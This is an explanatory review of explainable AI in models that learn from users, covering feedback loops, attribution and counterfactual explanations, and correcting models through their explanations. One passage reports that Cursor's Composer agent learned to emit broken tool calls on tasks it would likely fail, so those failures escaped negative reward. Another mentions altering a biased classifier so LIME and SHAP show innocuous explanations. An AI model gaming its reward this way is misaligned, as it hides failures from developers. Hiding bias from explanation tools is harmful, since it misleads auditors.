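# Explainable AI in models that learn from their users: transparency, fairness and appropriate reliance

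## How models learn from their users, and what explanations are meant to do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model gave a particular output. Most XAI methods assume that a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how inputs become outputs) stay fixed after release. Many models in use, however, are adaptive, meaning that their parameters or stored information change after release. These changes can come from what users do: a film recommender changes with its viewers' ratings, a spam filter with the messages people move out of the junk folder, and a credit model with the repayment records of the customers it approved.

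With an adaptive model, explanations are part of a feedback loop. A person sees an output, perhaps with reasons attached, and responds. The response becomes training data for a model update, which is any retraining, fine-tuning or online learning step that replaces one version of the model with another. The next output may then come with different reasons, so an explanation has to meet people's needs while the model it explains keeps changing.

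### Labels, corrections, ratings and consequences

The most familiar way to teach a model is to label examples. In active learning, the software picks cases the model is unsure about, a person labels them, and the model trains on the labels. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that the person labelling is not shown what the model has learned so far or what difference the last label made.

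Users can give a model more information by correcting its explanation than by labelling an example. EluciDebug, a research prototype that sorts email, displays the words behind each classification and lets the user turn their weights up or down. The user can then specify that the word "baseball" should count towards "personal" from now on, instead of only labelling a colleague's message about baseball as personal rather than work. Other systems that Teso and colleagues survey let people redraw the highlighted region of an image or edit a rule directly.

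Models also learn from ratings. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, distinguish explicit feedback, such as a score for a film, from implicit feedback, such as giving up on the film halfway. Implicit feedback is noisy but plentiful. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handled over 400 million requests a day. The company also reported that it trains the model on which suggestions programmers accept and which they reject, though presumably very few of them think of this as teaching the model.

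Developers also have to turn users' behaviour into a reward for training, and this can go wrong when the reward doesn't match what users want. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe such a case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which covers Cursor's coding agent, Composer. Users wanted working code, but the training pipeline at first discarded any example containing an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then never earned a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

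People can also change models without giving feedback. Suppose a bank charges more interest to applicants whom its model rates as risky. The higher payments make default more likely, the defaults enter the bank's records, and the next model trains on those records. Any process like this, in which a model's outputs shape the data for its next round of training, is a feedback loop. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they predict. Ordinary theory assumes a fixed distribution of cases, whereas the paper uses a distribution that depends on the model, written D(θ), which describes the data that appear once people act on a model with parameters θ. Repeated retraining may reach a stable point, where training on the data that result from using the model no longer changes it, but only under certain conditions.

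Explanations can feed that loop directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats recourse, which is advice to an affected person on how to get a better decision, as a case of performative prediction. This seems right, because a lender that tells every refused applicant which figure to raise will soon have applicants who have raised it, and the figure may then predict repayment less well than before.

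### Occasional, regular and continuous updating

The usual reason for updating a model is drift, a change over time in the data it receives or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If a hospital replaces its records software, or the neighbourhood around it grows richer, a diagnostic model trained on earlier patients can become less accurate. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, distinguishes three updating schedules. Conventional updating is occasional: a user or an audit finds a fault, and the developers gather new data and retrain the model. Under dynamic updating, the developers monitor performance constantly and revise the model regularly, but each revision is still a separate event with its own data collection. Under continuous updating, data collection is part of normal operation, and the model is trained on new cases to improve it as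 well as to maintain it.

Composer learns from its users about as continuously as any large model does. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the rate at which the agent's edits remained in the code rose by 2.28%. These gains are modest, but they can accumulate when the cycle repeats several times a day.

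At that pace, it is hard to say what an update is. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note in *Managing explanations*, a Financial Stability Institute paper, that some rules on financial models require firms to follow a set process whenever a model changes, but that nobody has specified what counts as a change for AI models, some of which update automatically as data arrive. Updates can also make a model worse, and Hatherley cites evidence that adding training data sometimes lowers overall accuracy or hurts the group the model already serves worst. Users may also be unable to say why the same input now gives a different output, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity. Sokol and Flach say that people who give feedback should know whether it takes effect at once or after a delay.

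### Explaining one refused loan

Suppose a lender scores each applicant's income and account age from 0 to 10, multiplies them by weights of 0.6 and 0.4, adds the results and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant with income 5 and account age 4 gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, so the lender refuses the application. This model has only two weights so that anyone can check each explanation by hand.

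One type of explanation, feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from an email, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, usually with only a handful of features, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues require the simple model to match the complex one only near the original input, since a few coefficients could hardly describe a large network everywhere. The lender's model is already linear, so an unrestricted linear fit to the two scores would return 0.6 and 0.4.

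SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory. It starts from the average prediction and asks how far each feature moves the output from there, averaging over every order in which the features could enter. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions of this additive type has three properties they consider desirable, among them that the contributions add up exactly to the prediction. For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, the calculation collapses to

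contribution of a feature = weight × (applicant's value − average value).

Let the average applicant have 5 for both income and account age.

| | Weight | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Account age | 0.4 | 4 | 5 | −0.4 |
| Score | | 4.6 | 5.0 | −0.4 |

By this explanation, the whole shortfall comes from account age. But the contributions depend on the applicant used for comparison. If the average applicant had 4 for both income and account age, the same person with the same score would get +0.6 from income and 0 from account age. The contributions also depend on the assumption that income and account age are independent, which is doubtful for real borrowers because their incomes and account histories probably rise together.

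A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant at 4.6 would be approved if their income rose to 5.67, since 0.6 × 5.67 + 0.4 × 4 is just over 5. Raising their account age to 5 instead would also work. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, because the smallest change isn't always one that a person can make. They intend counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result in future. They explicitly tie that last aim to the current model, which is an important qualification when the model is adaptive.

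The attribution gives income a contribution of zero, while the counterfactual recommends raising income. Both are correct, because SHAP compares the applicant with the average and the counterfactual compares the applicant with the threshold. But an ordinary borrower could understandably read "income: 0" as "income doesn't matter".

This bears on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility, because an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss what drove the output. Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that need not agree. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes checking how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, or altering the features it ranks as important and seeing whether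 the output changes. A more practical test, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies to language models, is whether seeing the explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. In the lender example, an observer who takes "income 0, account age −0.4" at face value would expect an applicant with income 6 and account age 4 to fail as well. That applicant scores 5.2 and gets the loan, so the SHAP values mislead an observer who doesn't know how they are defined, even though they are correct by that definition.

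### Four expectations

Surveys of the field tend to open with a list of what explanations are for. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) lists transparency, trust, fairness, safety, accountability and debugging. In adaptive models, explanations are meant to serve four main purposes.

Transparency is the most obvious aim of explanation. If people can see how a system reaches its outputs, they can use it where it is strong, avoid it where it is weak, and object when it gets their own case wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that a regulator is unlikely to trust a bank model whose results nobody can understand. When the model changes, transparency has to cover the change too, because an accurate account of last month's version may be no use to someone turned down by this month's.

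Explanations are meant to improve fairness by letting people see a bias and correct it. The bias would be obvious if an attribution gave weight to an applicant's sex. It is harder to spot when it comes through a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one. Account age could be a proxy, because recent immigrants tend to have short banking histories in their new country. SHAP can in principle help, because an analyst can use it to divide the gap in average scores between two groups among the features and look for the one that accounts for most of it.

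Explanations should also lead to correct behaviour by exposing models that get the right answer for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on held-out examples, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word is a confounder, a feature that is associated with the right answer in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it. The held-out posts had the same headers, so the problem didn't show up in the accuracy figure. In another experiment with newsgroup posts, people without expertise used LIME's explanations to find and remove such words, and the classifier improved a good deal. This is the most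 direct link between explanation and learning from users, because users can report a bad reason once they can see it.

The fourth expectation is appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose software predicts flu and lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The doctor can use medical knowledge to judge whether those reasons are good and accept or reject the prediction. Without them, the doctor would have only the software's track record to go on. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the explanation being faithful and the doctor scrutinising it.

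Mumuni and Mumuni list "trust" in place of this last item, as does much of the literature. But trust is an attitude that users report, while reliance is what they do with the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that someone may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) adds the reverse case, in which people claim to trust a system but behave as if they don't. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't establish how people will act. Heavy reliance isn't automatically good either. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation from an accurate model will usually be right, but has shown no ability to spot the bad ones. Accepting a bad one is overreliance, which means following AI advice that is wrong. An explanation that made everyone trust the model more would worsen overreliance whenever the model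 was mistaken. It is also unclear whether explanations raise trust. Visser (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, found the experimental evidence mixed or inconclusive.

### Foundation or distraction?

Baker and Xiang (2023) make the most ambitious claim for explanation in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*. Earlier frameworks listed explainability as one pillar of responsible AI among several, but Baker and Xiang argue that fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety all depend on it. They reason that people can't assess or improve any of these in a system they can't see into. They support this with a broad review of studies in which explanation tools helped with each one. The review shows that explanations can serve these purposes, but not how often they do for ordinary users looking at a deployed system.

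Pi (2023) argues in *Beyond XAI* that explainability is only one facet of responsible AI. Earlier research supports this view by showing that someone can modify a biased classifier so that the explanation tools LIME and SHAP produce innocuous explanations of it while the bias remains. Pi also doubts that an explanation alone lets people contest a decision, because somebody still has to decide who may complain, about what, and who must answer.

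Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, arguing that post-hoc explanation, which analysts add to an opaque model after training, is paradoxical. They argue that such an explanation is a second, simpler model. If it matched the original completely, the original would not be a black box and would need no explaining. If it doesn't match, it is unfaithful, or at best nobody knows how faithful it is. They would rather have qualified experts verify a system's predictions against real outcomes.

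This argument is weaker than it seems. A simple model can be accurate around one case and very inaccurate elsewhere, and LIME is only meant to be accurate around one case. A counterfactual doesn't need a second model, because running the lender's own model with an income of 5.67 is enough to check that this income brings approval. Afroogh and colleagues also exclude debugging from their criticism, so their argument applies mainly to explanations meant to win users' trust. And they cite, with approval, a review of 34 XAI systems which found that interactive adaptation helped users' understanding most but was the feature the systems offered least. That finding supports putting explanations into a feedback loop more than it supports abandoning them.

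Other critics think the field is confused but salvageable. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, blames its conflicting metrics and failed sanity checks on the neglect of causal models, which he believes would supply the missing standard for a correct explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method and only 11% included a user study. The sample leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common, so it describes the people who build the methods better than it describes everyone who tests them.

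Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three quarters found them moderately or significantly helpful, which suggests that explanations have some use, though the researchers concede that people who like these tools were probably more likely to respond. However, 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The researchers' main complaint is that people generate an explanation, look at it and discard it, because most systems give them no way to feed an objection to a stated reason back into the model.

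## Correcting a model by correcting its explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, a model shows why it gave an answer, the user can correct both the answer and the reasons, and the next model update uses both corrections. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed this method as an extension of active learning, where users supply only labels.

Labels can't teach a model which of two rules to use when both fit the data equally well. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, demonstrated this with images five pixels by five. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. A network can classify every image correctly by looking only at the corners or only at the top row, but the networks Ross and colleagues trained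 always learned the corner rule. Labelling more of these images would never have taught them the top-row rule, because every label is consistent with both rules.

### The loop

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, put the various methods of this kind into a common form. With the prediction counted as a step of its own, the loop runs like this:

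1. Select a case from a pool that nobody has checked yet.
2. Predict its label.
3. Explain the prediction, for instance with LIME.
4. Obtain the user's correction of the label, the reasons or both.
5. Revise the model by retraining it with the correction, then go back to step 1.

The loop stops when the user's time runs out or the model is good enough.

In step 4, a user who finds both the answer and the reasons right does nothing. If the answer is wrong, the user only supplies the correct label, because Teso and Kersting assume that a wrong answer must have had wrong reasons. They add a third case to active learning, where the answer is right but the reasons are wrong, as when a classifier files a newsgroup post under atheism because its header contains "Posting". Ordinary active learning would count this as a success because the label is correct. In the new loop, the user marks the parts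 of the explanation that shouldn't have counted.

Active learning is poor at finding predictions that are right for the wrong reasons, because it favours uncertain examples, whereas a confounder tends to make a model confident and, on the training data, correct. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing photographs for correction. In most of their runs, corrections helped more on photographs that the model had classified correctly with over 90% confidence than on uncertain ones. This contradicts the usual advice for active learning, but it makes sense if the aim is to find bad reasons.

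### Two ways of revising the model

Teso and Kersting's own method, CAIPI, turns each correction into new training data. For every feature the user marks, CAIPI makes a few copies of the example, which Teso and Kersting call counterexamples. In each copy, that feature has a different value, such as a random one, and everything else stays the same, including the label. If a user marks three words and CAIPI makes five copies per word, the training set grows by fifteen examples. In these copies the marked words no longer predict the label, so a model that relies on them makes mistakes in training and has to change. CAIPI uses LIME to explain predictions, but it works with any model and any explainer because it changes only the data.

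Ross and colleagues leave the data alone and change the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. They explain a prediction by its input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when each input feature changes slightly. Users record their objections in a table A, where A_nd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. The loss is then

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

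The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to that class. The λ₁ term penalises wrong reasons. It sums the squared gradients at the marked features, so training can reduce it only by making the output less sensitive to those features. The λ₂ term is a standard way to keep the parameters θ small.

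Ross and colleagues penalize large gradients on features marked irrelevant rather than rewarding large gradients on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a good gradient should be. They prefer a penalty to deleting the marked features because people's marks may be imprecise. Developers usually choose a setting like the penalty's strength, λ₁, by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. But if those data contain the same confounder, a model that exploits it may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons are about the same size. Far beyond that point, the model ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

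They also offer a method for users who can't say which features are irrelevant. The software trains one model, marks the features with the largest gradients as off limits, trains another model under that restriction, and repeats this until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then reviews the models and picks the one whose predictions rely on the most sensible features, which is probably easier than marking features from scratch.

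### One correction worked by hand

Suppose a classifier scores each newsgroup post on two features. Content is +1 if the post uses atheist vocabulary and −1 if it uses Christian vocabulary. Header is +1 if the header contains "Posting" and −1 if it doesn't. The score is w₁ × content + w₂ × header, and it should be +1 for atheist posts and −1 for Christian ones. In the training data, every atheist post has "Posting" in its header and no Christian post does. So any two weights that add to 1 fit the data perfectly, and training happens to stop at 0.2 for content and 0.8 for header.

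The model correctly scores an atheist post as 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The explanation attributes 0.2 of this score to the content and 0.8 to the header, and the user marks the header as irrelevant. CAIPI then copies the post, flips the header to −1 and keeps the label. The current model scores the copy as 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which puts it in the wrong class. To fit both versions, the content weight w₁ and the header weight w₂ must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 1, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

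The gradient penalty gives the same weights without the copy. If the loss uses squared errors instead of logarithms, to simplify the arithmetic, the gradient of the score with respect to the header is w₂. The current model's penalty for this post is therefore λ₁ × 0.8², or 0.64λ₁. Weights of 1 and 0 fit the labels equally well and incur no penalty. Before the correction, a Christian post with "Posting" in its header would have scored −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 and been misclassified, but now it scores −1.

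Suppose a third feature, the header word "Host", appears in exactly the same posts as "Posting". If the user marks only "Posting", either method brings that word's weight to zero, but weights of 0.2 for content and 0.8 for "Host" still fit everything. The model can therefore replace one bad reason with another. A further round of the loop can fix this if the next explanation includes "Host" and the user recognises it as a confounder.

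Simulations suggest that this is a real limitation. In *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025), penalties reduced a model's reliance on a confounder that was correlated with known concepts, but failed when it was correlated with unknown ones, presumably because the model had no legitimate feature to use instead. One common penalty, which favours models that use few features, increased the reliance by putting all the weight on the confounder, since that single feature could stand in for two unknown concepts. Teso and Kersting, by contrast, had found a preference for few features helpful. On the five-by-five images, their corrections barely affected a standard classifier but clearly steered one designed to use few pixels. The results probably differ because the legitimate rules for those images were simple and the model could express them.

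### Results on images with planted confounders

The standard benchmark is a set of images with a deliberately misleading cue. In 2017 Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. Penalising the gradients inside the squares brought test accuracy back to the level for ordinary digits.

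In 2018, Teso and Kersting added the same kind of misleading square to images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 clothing pictures. Accuracy without corrections was 48%. One counterexample per training image raised it to 82%, and several per image raised it above the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty. Even one counterexample per image required a simulated user to mark the square in every training image.

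Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods in 2022. Four penalise attributions that fall on the confounder, but they calculate the attributions differently. The first uses the input gradient, and the second uses GradCAM, which produces a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer of an image network. The third uses influence functions and the fourth uses contextual decomposition, both of which are more elaborate than the input gradient. The fifth method, HINT, rewards attributions that fall on the right region, and the sixth uses CAIPI's counterexamples. The table gives accuracy on test images in per cent.

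| | Digits with decoys | Clothing with decoys | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| GradCAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Trained without decoys | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |

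All six methods work on the digits, but HINT doesn't help on the clothing. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the right reason isn't enough, which is plausible because a model can attend to the shirt and the square at once.

The skin-lesion images are the most realistic test, and no method improved accuracy on them. Some of these images show a coloured patch beside the lesion, which the network can use as a clue to the diagnosis. Friedrich and colleagues removed images with patches from the test set and still saw no gain. The patches may not have reduced the network's accuracy much. The network may also have switched to other confounders, like "Host" in the worked example. After the correction for patches, some explanations highlighted dark corners in the images, which the researchers hadn't known to be a problem. This discovery is useful, but it also suggests that one round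 of corrections may not be enough.

Friedrich and colleagues also gave each method useless feedback, marking a small strip that contained neither the digit nor the square. More studies should copy this check. Such feedback should have little effect on a sound method. The contextual-decomposition penalty raised accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 points it gained from correct feedback, so the improvement wasn't due to the user. The influence-function penalty lowered accuracy by 22.1 points. The input-gradient penalty (up 3.3 points) and counterexamples (up 0.3) passed the test reasonably well.

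The input-gradient penalty handled incomplete feedback better than counterexamples did. When the simulated user marked only the top half of each square, the penalty still gained 19.6 points on the digits, compared with 19.9 when the user marked the whole square. The gain from counterexamples fell from 20 points to 6.7, because the unmarked half of the square remained in every copy. Counterexamples also needed many more corrections than the gradient penalty, which needed only a few dozen.

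Most of these experiments apply corrections from the start of training, but users of an adaptive model can only correct it after it has learned the wrong thing. Friedrich and colleagues let a network train on the decoy images for 50 passes through the data before applying the corrections. All the methods repaired the network except the influence-function and contextual-decomposition penalties. Developers may therefore not have to retrain a model from scratch when users find a confounder after release.

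### Clean explanations and unchanged models

Ross and colleagues reasoned that forcing a model's explanation to improve should also improve the model's behaviour, provided the explanation describes that behaviour faithfully. A gradient describes how the model's output responds to very small changes in the input. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) object in *Right for Better Reasons* that gradients, like many other popular explanations, only approximate the model's decision boundary. Penalising one approximation may therefore correct that approximation without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

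To check for this, Friedrich and colleagues devised a wrong-reason score. They take an attribution map, set its negative values to zero, rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1, and call a pixel active if its value exceeds a threshold. The score is the percentage of the confounder's pixels that are active, so 100% means the explanation highlights the whole grey square.

Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, used this score to test whether penalising several explainers at once works better than penalising one. XIL stands for explanatory interactive learning. The table shows wrong-reason scores in per cent on the digits with decoys. The last column shows the result of combining the input-gradient, GradCAM and influence-function penalties. Integrated gradients, in the third row, is related to the input gradient but adds up gradients between a neutral image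 and the real one.

| Explainer used for checking | No correction | Input-gradient penalty | GradCAM penalty | Three penalties combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| GradCAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 27.9 |

Penalizing input gradients removes the confounder from them, but LIME still highlights about a third of it. Combining explainers reduces every gradient-based score to 3.5% or less with little loss of accuracy (98.3% against 98.8%), but LIME's score falls only from 32.1% to 27.9%. Each extra explainer also slows training, and no combination can include every explainer.

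LIME may not be right, though. The network with the input-gradient penalty scored 98.8% on test images whose squares had random shades, the same as a network trained without squares. It could hardly have done that if it still relied heavily on the shade, so some of LIME's 32% is probably error. It would help to know what LIME scores on a network trained without squares. GradCAM can err in the opposite direction. In an example from Friedrich and colleagues' 2022 comparison, it doesn't highlight the corner for the uncorrected network, although the accuracy figures show that this network was using the square.

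Since explainers disagree and can be wrong in both directions, a better test is to change the confounder and see what the model does. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, did this with pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They added one of three confounders: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background matched to the type of clothing, or a colour tint over the whole image. They then tested each model on images in which the confounder was random.

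Penalties on attributions made the explanations look much better, raising the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on the test images rose by at most 1.6 points. Using the same marks to change the training data raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. The best of these methods trained the network on extra copies of each image with the background removed. It worked well for patches and strongly confounded backgrounds, but less well for the tint, because removing the background leaves the tint on the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on test images with a random confounder. Few developers have such images, so the gains in practice could well be smaller.

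These gains are much smaller than the recoveries on decoy digits, partly because the averages include weak confounders, which leave little to repair. The correction was probably harder too. On the digits, the penalty covered only a small square, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues penalised attributions to anything outside the clothing. Their setting seems closer to what users of real software would face, since real backgrounds are cluttered and a user is more likely to outline the object than every distraction around it.

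Penalties can still change behaviour in larger models under the right conditions. *GridVQA-X* (2026) applies them to models that answer questions about images, penalising attention or bounding boxes that miss the relevant objects. By adjusting this penalty and the weight on correct answers, the researchers produced one model that used the right spatial relations and another that exploited misleading statistical patterns, so that they could test explanation methods on both. But they had planted those patterns themselves and knew exactly which evidence was correct.

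The findings of Dembinsky and colleagues are a problem for anyone correcting a live model. A user might mark the background as irrelevant, see the next version's explanation highlight the shirt, and reasonably conclude that the correction worked, when the model may still be using the background almost as much as before. The user would learn more by swapping the background and checking whether the answer changes, so correction software ought to offer that test as well as a new explanation.

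Explanations may be more useful for finding a confounder than for removing it. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) lists two other remedies that don't use explanations in the loss. Developers can label training examples by whether the confounder indicates the correct or incorrect label, or add examples in which it indicates no label. Both remedies require someone to know what the confounder is, and explanations are a good way to identify it.

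Accuracy figures need care as well. In the experiments by Satriani and colleagues on photographs of people, the run with the best focus used five counterexamples per corrected image. The overlap between the model's heat map and the person rose from 0.316 to 0.502 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy fell from 74.58% to 66.10%. The overlap is more believable here than it would be after a penalty, because counterexamples don't train the heat map directly. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because if the test photographs share the biases of the training photographs, a model that stops using the background loses some guesses that were correct only because of it. The model could also simply be worse, and testing it on photographs from the same source can't show which explanation is right. The best accuracy in any run was 75.42%, an improvement of about two pictures on a test set of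 257.

### Corrections from real people

Nearly all of these results come from simulated users who never make a mistake. Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 students, but otherwise used simulated corrections that were always right and complete. Satriani and colleagues took their corrections from existing outlines of the people in the photographs, and Dembinsky and colleagues took theirs from the known position of the clothing.

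In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) collected corrections from 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box around the area that had supposedly led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. In the first of two experiments, the participants' boxes covered on average 76% of the correct area. Coverage was 88% on easy photographs and 62% on difficult ones. It was lower when the model's box needed correcting (69%) than when it was already right (80%).

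Pesenti and colleagues couldn't test whether boxes of this quality would repair a model, because their classifier was fictitious and nobody retrained it. The half-marked squares suggest that a gradient penalty would work with such boxes, while counterexamples might not. But neither the half-marked squares nor the useless strips resemble the most damaging mistake, which is to mark a good reason as irrelevant. If the user in the worked example had marked content instead of the header, training would have moved the weights to 0 and 1. The classifier would then have relied entirely on "Posting", and its accuracy on the training data would still have been perfect.

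Mistakes like this are a reason to make corrections easy to undo. Teso and colleagues include this in their principles for correcting models through explanations, along with always honouring users' feedback and showing them its effect. They conclude that no general method satisfies all the principles. A soft penalty, for example, doesn't guarantee that the model will follow a correction, because the labels can outweigh the penalty. EluciDebug could apply corrections exactly because its users changed the weights themselves, but that is only practical in a model simple enough for people to read.

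### Correcting concepts instead of pixels

Some objections are hard to express by marking pixels. For example, a user may want a model to ignore an object's shape, but can't mark the shape without also marking the object. Concept bottleneck models let users correct named concepts instead, which is easier. One part of the model detects these concepts in the input, and another part computes the answer from them alone. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model wrongly detects dots in a skin image, so the user switches "dots" off and the model recalculates its answer.

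This kind of correction fixes a single answer but doesn't change the detector, so it may find dots in the next image of unmarked skin too, unless the developers store the correction and retrain. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe a more lasting version for networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with typical parts learned in training. Users specify which typical parts the network may use, and the network learns from that.

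Users can also make corrections in words. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the model's concepts form a written caption, and a text classifier computes the answer from it. The researchers took images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong and added one correct concept to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points across the datasets without retraining. On pictures of flowers, it went from 60.6% to 72.8%. These gains are probably close to the most that one added concept could achieve, because the researchers chose the top-ranked concept of the image's true class, which a user who needed the classifier would not know.

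People also disagree about which concepts are present. For *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), two of the researchers independently labelled concepts in the test materials. They agreed on 90% of the labels for bird photographs but only 74% for phishing emails. If people who know the definitions well disagree that often, some of the corrections that users make to a phishing filter will be differences of opinion. Errors in the concepts still do harm, because the bird experiment suggests that people who see a wrongly detected concept may reject a correct prediction. Letting them correct the concept may make this less likely.

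People sometimes change a concept even when they don't think it is wrong. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only about half of the experts' changes corrected an error. Lay people with an accurate model mostly adjusted concepts that needed no correction, apparently to learn how the model would respond. Testing a model this way is sensible, but software that retrained on every change would treat these tests as corrections.

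## How people behave when they teach a model that explains itself

People who can see a model's reasons may understand it better and correct it faster. They may also start to agree with its mistakes, which could then return to the model as training data.

### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, treat personalising a model as a kind of debugging, in which the user edits the words behind the program's choice instead of labelling examples. Labelling can be slow and ambiguous. If a user files a colleague's messages about hockey in a "sports" folder, the season may end before the program has enough examples, and it may learn to sort messages by sender rather than by topic.

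Kulesza and colleagues expected this exchange to improve users' mental models, their working ideas of how a system behaves and where it fails. They wanted explanations to be sound (everything in them is true of the model) and complete (they leave out nothing important), but not overwhelming. These aims conflict in a large model. An explanation that shows only the ten strongest of 10,000 words is readable but incomplete.

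Their email sorter, EluciDebug, avoids most of the conflict by using a model that is simple enough to display. It is a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each folder c for a message d in proportion to

Pr(c) × Π Pr(w | c)^f

Here Pr(c) is the folder's share of the training messages, Pr(w | c) is how common the word w is in that folder, and f is the number of times w appears in the message. Π means the classifier multiplies together the terms for all the words. A bar chart shows the folder sizes, and a word cloud shows which folder each word makes more likely and by how much.

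Suppose "Stanley" is four times as common in the hockey folder as in the baseball folder, but the hockey folder is half the size. If "Stanley" appears once in a message and the other words favour neither folder, the odds are 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, for hockey. A user who sees both parts of the explanation can tell whether a mistake came from a word or from the difference in folder size.

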